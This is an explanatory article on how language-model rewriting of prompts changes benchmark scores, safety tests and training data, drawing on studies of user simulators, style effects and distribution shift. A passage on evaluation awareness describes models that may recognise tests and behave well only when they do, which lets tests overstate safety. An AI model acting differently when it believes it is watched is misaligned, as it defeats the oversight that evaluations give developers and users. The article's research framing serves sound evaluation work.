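# Rewriting user prompts with a language model: what it does to test and training data

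## What does it mean to rewrite prompts with a language model, and who does it?

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives to a language model. In prompt rewriting, one language model turns the prompt into a new one by following a written instruction, such as "make this sound more casual". Another model, or sometimes the same one, then answers the new version. Companies build this step into products to give users better answers. Researchers use it to produce new versions of test questions, make safety tests resemble ordinary conversation, and get more training data from prompts they already have.

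The same model can make fewer mistakes, or refuse more often, on rewritten prompts than on the originals. To interpret its score, readers need to know how the rewriting changed the prompts.

### The pipeline

The prompt as it stood before rewriting is the original prompt, whether a user typed it or a researcher wrote it for a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). The model that rewrites it is the rewriter, its output is the rewritten prompt, and the model that receives this output is the target model. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, ran a pipeline with all the usual parts, to see whether models behave differently when a test reads like real use:

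1. They started from 371 original prompts. Each one describes a situation and tells the model to respond as a character in it, such as an employee or a tenant.
2. They wrote an instruction for the rewriter: compress the scenario into one conversational paragraph, work the question into the end, keep the facts and the intent, and leave out labels, bullets and headings.
3. The rewriter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced seven candidates for each prompt.
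4. A filter chose among them. It was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, and here the property was resemblance to real use. The highest-scoring candidate went forward, unless none beat the original, in which case the original stayed. The researchers also read through all 371 rewrites.
5. Six target models answered both versions, and a judge model labelled every answer as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

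A judge model is a language model that follows instructions to label or score what other models write. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found judges a workable substitute for human raters in basic quality and safety checks. But judges are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent wordings of the same judging instruction on ten questions. One judge preferred the same answer under both wordings on eight questions, and another did so on seven. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to treat the judge's prompt as part of the measurement.

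Some pipelines don't select among the rewrites. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and kept all the results, losing only 31 questions that the model refused to rewrite. Where a filter does select, it can matter as much as the instruction, so two teams with the same rewriter and instruction but different filters would end up with different prompts. Picking the best of seven rewrites by probe score shifts the whole set towards whatever the probe responds to. Xiong and colleagues found that the average gain grew with the number of candidates until it levelled off at about seven.

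To see how much a single rewrite can change, suppose a user types: "My landlord is keeping my whole $900 deposit because of scuff marks on the walls. I lived there for three years. Is that legal in Ohio?"

| Instruction | Rewritten prompt | What it adds or removes |
|---|---|---|
| More casual | landlord wont give back my 900 deposit bc of some scuffs on the walls, was there 3 yrs. is that even legal in ohio | Removes capitals and most punctuation. Also loses "whole", and "some scuffs" makes the damage sound slighter. |
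| Add context | I'm a nurse and I just moved out of an apartment in Columbus after three years. My couch left a few scuff marks on the walls, and I have photos. My landlord is keeping my whole $900 deposit. Is that legal in Ohio? | Adds a job, a city, a cause for the marks and photographic evidence, none of which came from the user. |
| Another format | State: Ohio. Tenancy: 3 years. Deposit: $900, all withheld. Reason: scuff marks on walls. Question: is this legal? | Keeps the facts but removes the speaker. A tenant, a landlord or an exam author could have written it. |
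| Shorter | Can a landlord keep a deposit over scuff marks? | Removes the state, the sum and the length of the tenancy. |

The nurse's job is irrelevant to the answer, but the couch and the photos bear on whether the marks count as ordinary wear. A model that answers that version more confidently has more information to base its answer on. The short version is a different question, because a good answer to it has to begin by saying that the law varies from place to place.

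### Four uses, and four meanings of "better"

Companies rewrite prompts in their products to give users better answers. ChatGPT's deep research feature, for example, searches the web and writes a report. Before it starts, an intermediate model asks the user clarifying questions and expands the request into a more detailed prompt. Developers who use the same kind of model through OpenAI's API have to build this step themselves if they want it. OpenAI's sample instruction for them tells the rewriting model to include as much detail as possible, but not to invent anything the user left out, and to describe missing details as open-ended.

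Image tools change prompts more freely. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the user requests a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which leaves it unclear who has the scarf. The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter and adds a "warm, heartwarming style". Microsoft also rewrites every prompt sent to the image model DALL-E 3 on its Azure service, and customers cannot turn this off. By contrast, developers run Anthropic's prompt improver by hand. It adds sections, XML tags and step-by-step reasoning instructions, which make answers longer and slower. OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* guide warns that an optimized prompt can do worse than the original on specific inputs.

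For benchmarks, a "better" question usually has new wording and the same correct answer, which was the goal of Lunardi and colleagues. But *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites questions to change how hard they are, so that they fill parts of the difficulty scale where a benchmark has no questions.

Safety researchers also worry about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, which may change how it behaves. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models it examined. But recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, according to work that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the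 test overstates its safety. For this purpose, a better prompt is harder to tell from real use and carries the same risk.

The remaining use is training. A developer with 10,000 prompts can have a rewriter produce five versions of each, collect answers to the originals and the rewrites, and train on 60,000 examples instead of 10,000. The developer can tell whether the rewrites were good only after training, from how well the model handles its users' prompts.

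These goals conflict. Anthropic's prompt improver adds the headings and labels that Xiong and colleagues told their rewriter to remove. Readers therefore learn very little from the claim that a rewriter improved the prompts unless they also know the purpose of the rewriting.

### Prompt distributions, and what a score averages over

A prompt distribution is how often each kind of prompt occurs in a test set, a training set or real use. A distribution shift is a difference between two such distributions, for example between the prompts in a benchmark and the prompts users type.

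Researchers who study what users type mostly use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the chats, and *WildChat* (2024) describes the first release of one million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns. The collection is not a representative sample of real use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that heavy users dominate, and that the service needed no login, which may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. A later release of 4.8 million conversations has odd spikes in its last months, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 on.

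Prompt distributions shift even when no model rewrites the prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared slices of WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity measure on which random slices scored 0.96. Slices from different periods scored 0.54, slices from different user groups 0.61, and slices from different regions 0.05. Seegmiller and Preum also trained small models on one slice, tested them on another, and compared them with models trained on data from the tested slice. The mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37% when the slices came from different periods, but lost 87% and won 2% when they came from different user groups. Because the user groups were slightly more alike than the periods, a similarity score alone is a poor guide to how much a shift will hurt performance.

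Rewriting produces a shift on purpose. Write $P(x)$ for the share of original prompts that are $x$, and $R(x' \mid x)$ for the probability that the rewriter and its filter turn $x$ into $x'$. The rewritten distribution is the original one passed through the rewriter:

$$P'(x') = \sum_x P(x)\,R(x' \mid x)$$

A test score is an average over prompts. If $s(x)$ is the target model's expected score on prompt $x$, then

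$$S(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,s(x), \qquad S(P') = \sum_x P'(x)\,s(x)$$

The model enters both averages through the same function $s$, but the different weights are enough to change the result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that a harm rate in a safety test is a property of the model together with the testing procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling, so changing any of these changes the rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population and the score as an estimate of that population's mean. Testing on ten times as many rewritten prompts therefore gives a more precise estimate of $S(P')$, but it doesn't turn that into an estimate of $S(P)$.

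In an invented example, a model errs on 12% of terse prompts and 4% of full ones. If 70% of users' prompts are terse, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6%. A rewriter then fills out most of the terse prompts, leaving only 10% of the set terse. The error rate halves to 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

Rankings can also flip. A second model that errs on 8% of both kinds of prompt beats the first on the original prompts (8% against 9.6%) and loses to it on the rewritten ones (8% against 4.8%). Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much a shift in difficulty can distort the gap between two models. Let $W$ be the average distance that a benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended mix, and $L$ the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. The gap measured on the benchmark is then off by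 at most $L \times W$. Ten of the 25 benchmarks they examined had a $W$ of at least a tenth of the scale, but this was measured against an even spread of difficulty, which is a neutral default rather than the mix found in real use.

The 4.8% error rate is the relevant one for products that rewrite prompts before the model sees them, as ChatGPT's deep research does, and the 9.6% rate is relevant for products that pass on what people type.

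The arithmetic also assumes that rewritten full prompts behave like naturally full ones, which may not be true. People who write full prompts may be asking easier questions, or may know what they want, and a rewriter cannot reproduce those differences by adding words. If the model errs on a share $e$ of the filled-out prompts, the overall error rate is 2.4% + 0.6$e$. That gives 4.8% when $e$ is 4%, 6.6% when $e$ is 7%, and the old 9.6% when the extra words do nothing. Human raters in *It's How You Ask* (2026) judged rewritten WildChat prompts less realistic than real ones, which is some reason to doubt the assumption.

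Real effects can also be much smaller than the invented one. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, more specific prompts gave higher average scores across 15 models. But the median model's overall score varied by only 0.034 between prompt versions, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models.

### Three reasons a score can move

Sometimes a rewrite changes only the wording of a question, and the model handles the new phrasing better or worse even though the correct answer is the same. Lunardi and colleagues interpret their results this way. On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, 28 of 34 models scored lower on paraphrases than on the original questions, while the models' ranking barely changed. This interpretation is plausible, and the original wording may have been in the models' training data, which would have inflated the original scores. But nobody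 checked the paraphrases by hand. The researchers note that models did equally well on the first and fifth paraphrases, which suggests that the paraphrases match one another but doesn't show that they match the original.

Another possible explanation is that the task itself has changed. Rewriters make edits that nobody requested, for instance to grammar or tone, as *RATE* (2024) observed in rewritten answers. Some edits also change the substance. *VoirDire* (2026), which deals with the calibration of judge models, therefore splits the effect of a rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the thing being evaluated, other unintended changes, and noise.

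Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the rewrite clearly changes the task. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a co-worker named Emily, and a colleague asks whether it is true that she misses deadlines. In the rewrite, a user who is competing with Emily wants advice on what to tell the colleague to make Emily look bad. The facts are nearly the same, but the model is now asked to help someone else lie instead of playing the liar, and that request is much more natural to refuse.

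Finally, the grading may no longer fit the prompt. The formula for $S(P')$ holds only if the scoring works equally well on every prompt, and often it doesn't. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave the small model Gemma-2 a set of science questions under 12 prompt templates. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored it by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, but only 0.005 when a judge model decided whether each answer matched the correct one. In a test with only 11 items in *Augur* (2026), a fine-tuned model's score fell from 73% to 0% under a generic prompt because it gave answers outside the five categories that the scoring allowed.

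A judge model does not solve the problem if its answer key was written for the old prompt. In the Emily example, the judge compares each response with an honest and a deceptive reply written for the employee's conversation at lunch, but after the rewrite the target model is advising a user. If the judge marks fewer responses to that prompt as deceptive, the new wording, the new task and the old answer key are all possible causes.

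## How do model-written prompts differ from the ones people type?

Language models tend to write longer, more complete and more polite prompts than people do, and their prompts resemble one another more. Most of the available studies give a model a task description or an article and have it write a user's prompt from scratch. Rewriting a large set of human prompts and comparing the two sets would be the most direct way to measure the differences. Rewritten prompts may stay closer to human ones because the model starts from the user's own words.

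### Search queries in a Danish encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. They took 1,000 real queries from the site's logs and, for comparison, had GPT-5.2 write 1,000 queries from encyclopedia articles, with some real queries in its instructions as examples of style. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rewrote each model-written query twice, once as a keyword phrase of 5 to 10 words and once as a natural question. It did not rewrite any of the real queries.

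| | Real queries | GPT-5.2 queries | Keyword rewrites | Conversational rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| With a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

A typical real query is "Menneskets anatomi" ("human anatomy"), while a typical conversational rewrite is a full sentence asking what distinguishes Impressionism from earlier European traditions of painting.

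The encyclopedia's system looks for relevant articles and has a model write an answer from them. If it finds none, it declines to answer. Hussain and Nielbo wanted to know when a language model should also help with the search. They compared hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with a comparison of meaning, to HyDE, which takes more compute. In HyDE, a model first writes a hypothetical answer, and the system looks for articles that resemble it. On real queries, hybrid search found sources 72.2% of the time and HyDE 86.4%, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. On the keyword rewrites, HyDE's gain over hybrid search was 32.9 points.

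That difference was large enough to change which search method scored higher. Hussain and Nielbo compared using HyDE on every query with a cascade, which tries hybrid search first and calls a model only when that finds nothing. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The cascade scored 0.14 points higher than HyDE on real queries, 0.14 lower on the keyword rewrites, and 0.01 higher on the conversational ones. A team that tested only on keyword rewrites would have picked HyDE, which gave slightly worse answers to real queries and took 96 seconds, compared with 66 for the cascade.

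The study's headline contrast is weaker because its two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. It reports that synthetic queries suggest a need for model help in over 90% of cases, against 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. Hybrid search alone found sources for 62% to 79% of the queries in the three synthetic sets, so by the same rule only 21% to 38% of those needed help.

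Hussain and Nielbo attribute the mismatch to long queries with a rich vocabulary, which share fewer words with the articles. Length can't be the main reason, because the keyword rewrites are as short as the real queries and were the most misleading. Vocabulary is a better candidate. One keyword rewrite reads "impressionisme fransk maleri 1800-tal stil", where a person might have typed only "impressionisme". The subject matter differs too, because GPT-5.2 wrote every query from an existing article, while people may search for things the encyclopedia doesn't cover. Changing the tone of the synthetic queries would not remove that difference.

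### Simulated customers

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's side of a conversation. Developers use simulators to test agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing an order. In the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the simulator gets a description of a customer's problem and writes the customer's messages from scratch. Two teams replaced the simulator with people, who read the same kind of description and typed their own messages.

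*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared customers simulated by GPT-4o with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 shopping tasks. GPT-4o was also the agent. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of simulated user turns and 19.9% of human ones, and questions appeared in 18.8% and 9.8%. But the messages were similar in length. Simulated ones averaged 13.4 words, and the averages for the different groups of participants ranged from 11.2 to 14.8.

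Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison, with 451 people, 165 tasks and 31 simulators. GPT-4o was again far more polite than people (49.0% of turns against 15.3%). Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of human turns. Seshadri and colleagues found similar average lengths, which is compatible with this result if people mix very short messages with long ones while the simulator writes mostly medium-length ones.

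In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, and the human needed eight.

The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with humans and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues think simulators make the task easier because they volunteer information and stay patient when the agent makes a mistake. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human answered "Wrong reservation" twice, while the simulator apologised and suggested what to do next.

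This explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary patience, politeness and information separately, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Human error may also matter. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with humans and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the agent's better results with simulators could therefore come from simulators following the task description more exactly than people do, whatever their style. A lower success rate also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four simulators that their developers had fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour all produced rates below the human one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complex role instructions.

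Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulators are unreliable for identifying hard tasks. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants on the tasks it failed in all five runs with a simulated customer. Part of this gap probably comes from using those same five runs to group the tasks. Some tasks landed in the hardest group through bad luck and would have looked easier in any new test, even with the same simulator.

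The people in both studies were also playing a role. They typed their own words, but their own money and holidays weren't at stake, and real customers may be even less patient. Old call-centre transcripts would not be a safe substitute, since people write differently to a chatbot than to a human agent.

### What a model does to human writing

One study did have models rewrite human text. van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, took 300 personal narratives, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise each one under three instructions. The first asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning. Averaged over the three models, this had the following effects:

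- Contractions fell by 31%. For example, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying".
- First-person pronouns fell by 9%.
- Vocabulary became more varied, by 53% on a standard measure of lexical diversity, and words became 8.5% longer.
- Commas rose by 67%. Dashes more than quadrupled, and the share of texts with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%.

All three models moved each of the study's 13 measures in the same direction, although GPT-5.4 changed the texts less than half as much as the other two. The changes were just as large when the instruction was only to rewrite the story, so the word "improve" did not cause them.

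The third instruction asked the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone. This reduced the average effect across the 13 measures by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. Statisticians conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. Contractions returned to roughly their original level, but vocabulary was still 35% more varied than in the originals, and the instruction barely reduced the loss of first-person wording. Sometimes it backfired. In a story whose author grew worried about a stranger online and sent a message, Claude added "Something inside me shifted".

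These texts are stories averaging 244 words, not prompts, and a one-line request for a recipe has few pronouns or commas to remove. Rewriters in testing pipelines also get more specific instructions, such as the one Xiong and colleagues wrote to remove labels and headings. Prompts would probably change in the same direction, since the direction was the same for three models from three companies, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

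### Does training as an assistant explain the pattern?

Many researchers blame the way companies train chat models for these differences. After a model has learned from a body of text, its developer trains it further to write the assistant's side of conversations and rewards helpful, complete and polite answers. These habits carry over when someone asks the model to write as a user. Researchers who study simulators call this assistant bias.

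The idea fits much of the evidence, including the extra politeness and the full sentences, but there are other possible causes. Communicating takes people time and energy, as *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out, and a model has no such reason to be brief. The text that models learn from before assistant training may also contain more edited prose than hurried typing. Van Nuenen notes that the narrative study cannot separate the effects of this earlier text, later training and the products' default settings.

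Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the bias inside a model:

1. They collected 720 real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, wrote two reflections on each conversation, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's.
3. They recorded the model's internal activations as it began each reflection, and subtracted the assistant average from the user average. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the topic largely cancels out. What remains is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the user role vector.
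4. They added this vector to the activations while the model wrote new requests. This technique is called steering.

A judge model rated the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and how gradually they gave information. Without steering, the average was 1.51. Strong steering towards the user raised it to 3.76, and steering the other way lowered it to 1.05. The unsteered model had no instruction to sound like a user, so comparing against it favors steering, but steering also scored higher than a version prompted to write a user-like message. Most of the 20 assistant-like traits measured, such as cooperativeness, pointed modestly away from the user direction.

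This is good evidence that the model represents a difference between writing as a user and writing as an assistant, and that the difference affects its style. It doesn't show that assistant training created the difference, because the study didn't compare the same model before and after that training. The study also relies mainly on one small model and on judge models instead of human raters.

Assistant habits may not fully explain the differences, because training a model to write as a user does not always remove them. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, put nearly twice as many order numbers, email addresses and similar details into each turn as people did. In some conversations it introduced itself as a customer service agent. UserLM-8B is a small model, however, so it may lack the skill for the role.

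Steering also had mixed results when Jeong and colleagues had the model play a struggling maths student. It raised the share of messages containing misunderstandings from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to the 21.5% for real students. But strong steering also raised the share expressing doubt from 39.4% to 57.2%, further from the real students' 33.7%. With or without steering, the simulator asked clarifying questions about twice as often as real students. Assistant bias therefore seems to be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

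### A shifted average and lost variety

Model-written prompts can differ from human ones in two ways. They can differ on average, for instance by being longer or more polite. They can also be less varied than prompts from real users, even when the averages match.

To see how, suppose that each prompt has a formality score $f$ and that the average over all original prompts is $\bar f$. A simple model of a rewriter is

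$$f' = m + k\,(f - \bar f)$$

where $f'$ is the score of the rewritten prompt, $m$ is the average after rewriting, and $k$ is the share of the differences between users that survives. Take three users with scores of 1, 5 and 9, and a rewriter that makes prompts more formal, with $m = 8$ and $k = 0.25$. Their rewritten prompts score 7, 8 and 9. Now add "be casual" to the instruction, and suppose that this lowers $m$ to 5 and leaves $k$ alone. The scores become 4, 5 and 6. The average is exactly right, but the very casual user and the very formal one have both disappeared.

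An instruction to be casual can easily have this effect because it sets the same target for every prompt. The rewriter moves each prompt towards its own default casual style, including prompts from people who write carefully. It has no instruction to preserve the differences between users.

This matters for test scores whenever a model has trouble with unusual prompts. If the target model in the example fails only on prompts with a score below 2, it fails for one of the three users when given the original prompts and for none when given the rewritten ones. Checking that the averages match would not reveal the problem.

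The Danish keyword rewrites show the same pattern in real data. The rewriter had instructions to use 5 to 10 words, and the mean length of its rewrites was close to that of real queries, but almost none were single words or long queries. Keyword style accounts for 94.8% of the rewrites, against 40.4% of real queries. People typed bare names, fragments and complete questions into the same search box. Some of the uniformity may come from the GPT-5.2 queries that the rewriter started from, since none of those was a single word.

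In the narrative study, van Nuenen measured how much 58 stylistic features varied from text to text. After Claude's revisions, 78% of them varied less, with a median reduction in variance of 26%. The share was 60% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Variety shrank even when the models were told to preserve the author's voice. This may be because revision makes different kinds of text more alike. Contractions, for example, fell sharply in the oral histories but hardly changed in the more formal recollections.

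van Nuenen also tried to match each revised story to its source by style alone, and succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's revisions and under 2% for the other two models. That test is harder to interpret, because a shift in the average can also cause mismatches. If every story becomes more formal, its nearest match may be an original that was formal to begin with.

Studies of other kinds of text have found similar differences, though in these the models wrote from scratch instead of rewriting human text. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares human and model answers to an open-ended survey question. The typical model answer had 31 words and four themes, while the typical human answer had 12 words and one theme. Although each model answer covered more, the model answers varied less in meaning as a group, with an average similarity to one another of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the human answers.

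Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, found a similar loss in simulated behaviour. They gave models the profiles and histories of real users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and asked them to predict actions such as likes and shares. Among real users, the variation within one person's behaviour was about 0.29 times the variation between people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so two different users looked almost as alike as one user at two times. The models had each person's history, so a lack of information about individuals can't fully explain this.

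Adding typos doesn't necessarily make model-written text resemble what people type. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compares students' answers about programming with model-written ones, including some from a model that writes with typos. In one of these, the model wrote that a piece of code is easier to read "becoz it has more spaces and indentations". The spelling is casual, but the sentence is a complete and orderly answer. Across the model versions, short answers averaged two to three times the length of the students' answers.

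More detailed instructions can also make one feature more human-like and others less so. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and turns with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Emotional language became rarer, despite the instruction. The test covered only 50 tasks and one prompt, so a different prompt might do better.

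Even when an instruction works, it may suit only some users. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use polite phrases sparingly, the agent's success rates with the simulator moved closer to its rates with Indian and Kenyan participants and with speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from its rates with Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English. All of these groups used polite phrases in 19% to 21% of their turns, so differences in politeness can't easily explain the result. Some of the change may be noise, because the set of tasks was small.

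Information about individual users seems to help more than steering every simulated user in the same way. When Jeong and colleagues gave their simulated maths student a profile of a particular person, along with the length of that person's messages, its similarity to the real conversation rose from 2.57 to 3.50 on a five-point scale. Steering without a profile raised it only from 2.61 to 2.73. When the model already had a profile of the person's writing style, strong steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20 because it weakened the traits that set each person apart. Other developers train generators on real WildChat prompts, which gives the model many examples of how people differ instead of one description of how they sound.

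## How far do results move when only the style of the prompt changes?

Changing the style of a prompt had mostly small average effects on results in four recent studies, which covered workplace writing, standard benchmarks, political questions and medical advice. The large effects tend to come from prompts that may have changed in more than style, which can easily happen when a language model writes them.

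### Workplace requests in two registers

Linguists have found that women, on average, use more hedges ("maybe", "sort of"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and collective words such as "we". In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field tested whether models respond differently to people who write this way. They used 427 real WildChat prompts: 200 requests for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each prompt twice, once in a hedged style with these features and once in a direct style with fewer of them. GPT-4 and three smaller open models then answered both versions.

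| GPT-4's answers | Emails, hedged prompt | Emails, direct prompt | Applications, hedged prompt | Applications, direct prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 201 | 212 | 284 | 284 |
| Letters per word | 4.92 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.0 | 51.4 | 34.3 | 30.7 |
| School grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Formality score | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 |

The formality scores come from the main experiment. The other rows are averages from a repeat in which each prompt also asked the model to sign off with a particular man's or woman's name.

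Direct prompts produced text that was slightly more formal and harder to read, but the gap was less than half a school grade. According to the abstract, hedged prompts also produced shorter answers. In the main experiment this was true only of GPT-4's emails, and in the repeat the difference was no longer statistically significant. For resignation letters, the text reports a significant difference in formality, but the table gives a p-value of 0.239, which is far from significant. With only 27 letters, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

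Some differences in the prompts had no measurable effect. The hedged prompts were 7 to 60 times as polite as the direct ones, but GPT-4 answered both in about equally polite and confident language. The sign-off name did not significantly affect any measure.

Prompt formality explains at most 8% of the variation in the answers' formality, so Van Koevering and Field argue that the models aren't just copying the style of the prompt. This is weak evidence against copying, because most of the variation probably comes from what the emails are about. A little copying could produce a small average gap between the answers without explaining much of the variation. The two versions of the email prompts differed by 15 points in formality and the answers by about 3, so a model that copied a fifth of the difference would produce that 3-point gap.

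Readers may not notice the difference between direct and hedged writing. In a partial check, GPT-4 compared direct and hedged versions of 105 job applications and resignation letters and judged which author seemed more competent. It rated 67 pairs a tie, chose the direct version in 25 and the hedged version in 11, and gave an unusable answer for the other two.

Some of the rewrites changed the request as well as the register. Three people compared 60 rewrites with the originals, and by majority vote 57 kept the same task. But "somewhat similar" was enough to pass, and the sample included only prompts under 500 characters. In one published example, the user wanted a cover letter for a sailing instructor and gave no gender, but the hedged version refers to "her passion for the water", probably because the instructions told GPT-4 to use more pronouns, including "she" and "her". Another hedged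 prompt suggests composing an email "together", and the answer begins with an offer of help before the draft. If the scores include that chatty opening, the answer will look less formal even if the email itself is just as formal.

A bigger problem is that three raters found the rewritten prompts less realistic than real ones, scoring them 3.84 on average against 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly all of that gap comes from the hedged register, which scored 3.35, while the direct register scored 4.33, about the same as real prompts. Realism is therefore a confound, because GPT-4 may have reacted either to the hedging or to a prompt that sounded odd. Limiting the comparison to hedged prompts that raters found realistic would help separate the two explanations.

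The hedged prompts probably sound odd because GPT-4 packed so many uncommon features into them. In WildChat, 5.1% of prompts written in full sentences contain a hedge, 4.4% a collective word and 0.66% a tag question. If these features occurred independently, about one prompt in 70,000 would contain all three. They probably occur together more often than that, but still rarely. The hedged email prompts averaged nine hedges each and about one tag question for every two prompts. A person who writes "maybe" once gives the model a much weaker signal, so the effect on that person's answer may be even smaller than the small effect in the table.

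### Benchmark questions in 1,200 voices

Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, tried a much wider range of styles. They didn't tell the rewriter which features to use. They gave it a persona, a short description of a person, and left it to work out how that person would write:

1. They took 100 descriptions, such as "a tour guide in Minnesota", and combined each with 12 attributes, such as "elderly" or "less than high school-educated". This gave 1,200 personas.
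2. Two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, rewrote benchmark texts as each persona. Their instructions were to keep the key information, add nothing, and refuse if they could not rephrase a text.
3. An entailment filter then removed rewrites that had lost too much. A text entails an answer if the answer follows from it. The filter is a language model that reads the rewritten text, a question and the correct answer, and outputs 1 if the text entails the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A rewrite stayed in the test if at least 75% of its questions passed.
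4. Ten models, with between 1 billion and 109 billion parameters, answered the remaining questions.

The benchmarks were CoQA (questions about short passages), CosmosQA (common sense), and DS-1000 (data-science coding problems). As a control, the rewriters also put every text into Standard American English. This works much like a neutral paraphrase, which changes the wording without aiming for a new style. It helps separate the effect of a persona from the effect of any rewriting.

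Truong and colleagues compared the quarter of personas with the best results to the quarter with the worst. The average gap was 20% on CoQA, 11% on CosmosQA and 28% on DS-1000. These are relative changes, although the paper calls them percentage points. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, solved 18% of coding problems with the best quarter and 12% with the worst, a drop of six percentage points, or one third. Its accuracy on CosmosQA fell from 78% to 73%.

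Picking the best and worst quarters after seeing the results also exaggerates how much style matters for a typical user. Even if all personas were equally easy to understand, some would come out ahead by chance. But chance can't explain everything, because on CoQA the same personas did badly across models (a correlation of 0.84). The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, where hardly any styles seem to be bad for models in general.

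A high correlation doesn't prove that style is the cause. If a rewrite drops a fact, every model will miss the question about it. In one original passage, a neighbour's daughter "bought the house next door last October", but in the rewrite she bought it "a while back". Nobody could tell the month from that version, yet it could still pass the 75% rule if most of the other questions remained answerable. Truong and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that kept only the individual questions that passed, and it made no meaningful difference. This makes lost facts a less likely explanation for the main result, provided that the filter works.

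To test the filter, they altered 77 correct CoQA answers by hand and asked several models whether the passage still supported them. Gemma wrongly accepted 13% and Qwen none. They still mainly report results from Gemma's filter, because it rejected more of the actual rewrites. The test is also easier than the filter's actual task, because they changed only the answers, while the filter has to detect when a rewriter has changed the passage.

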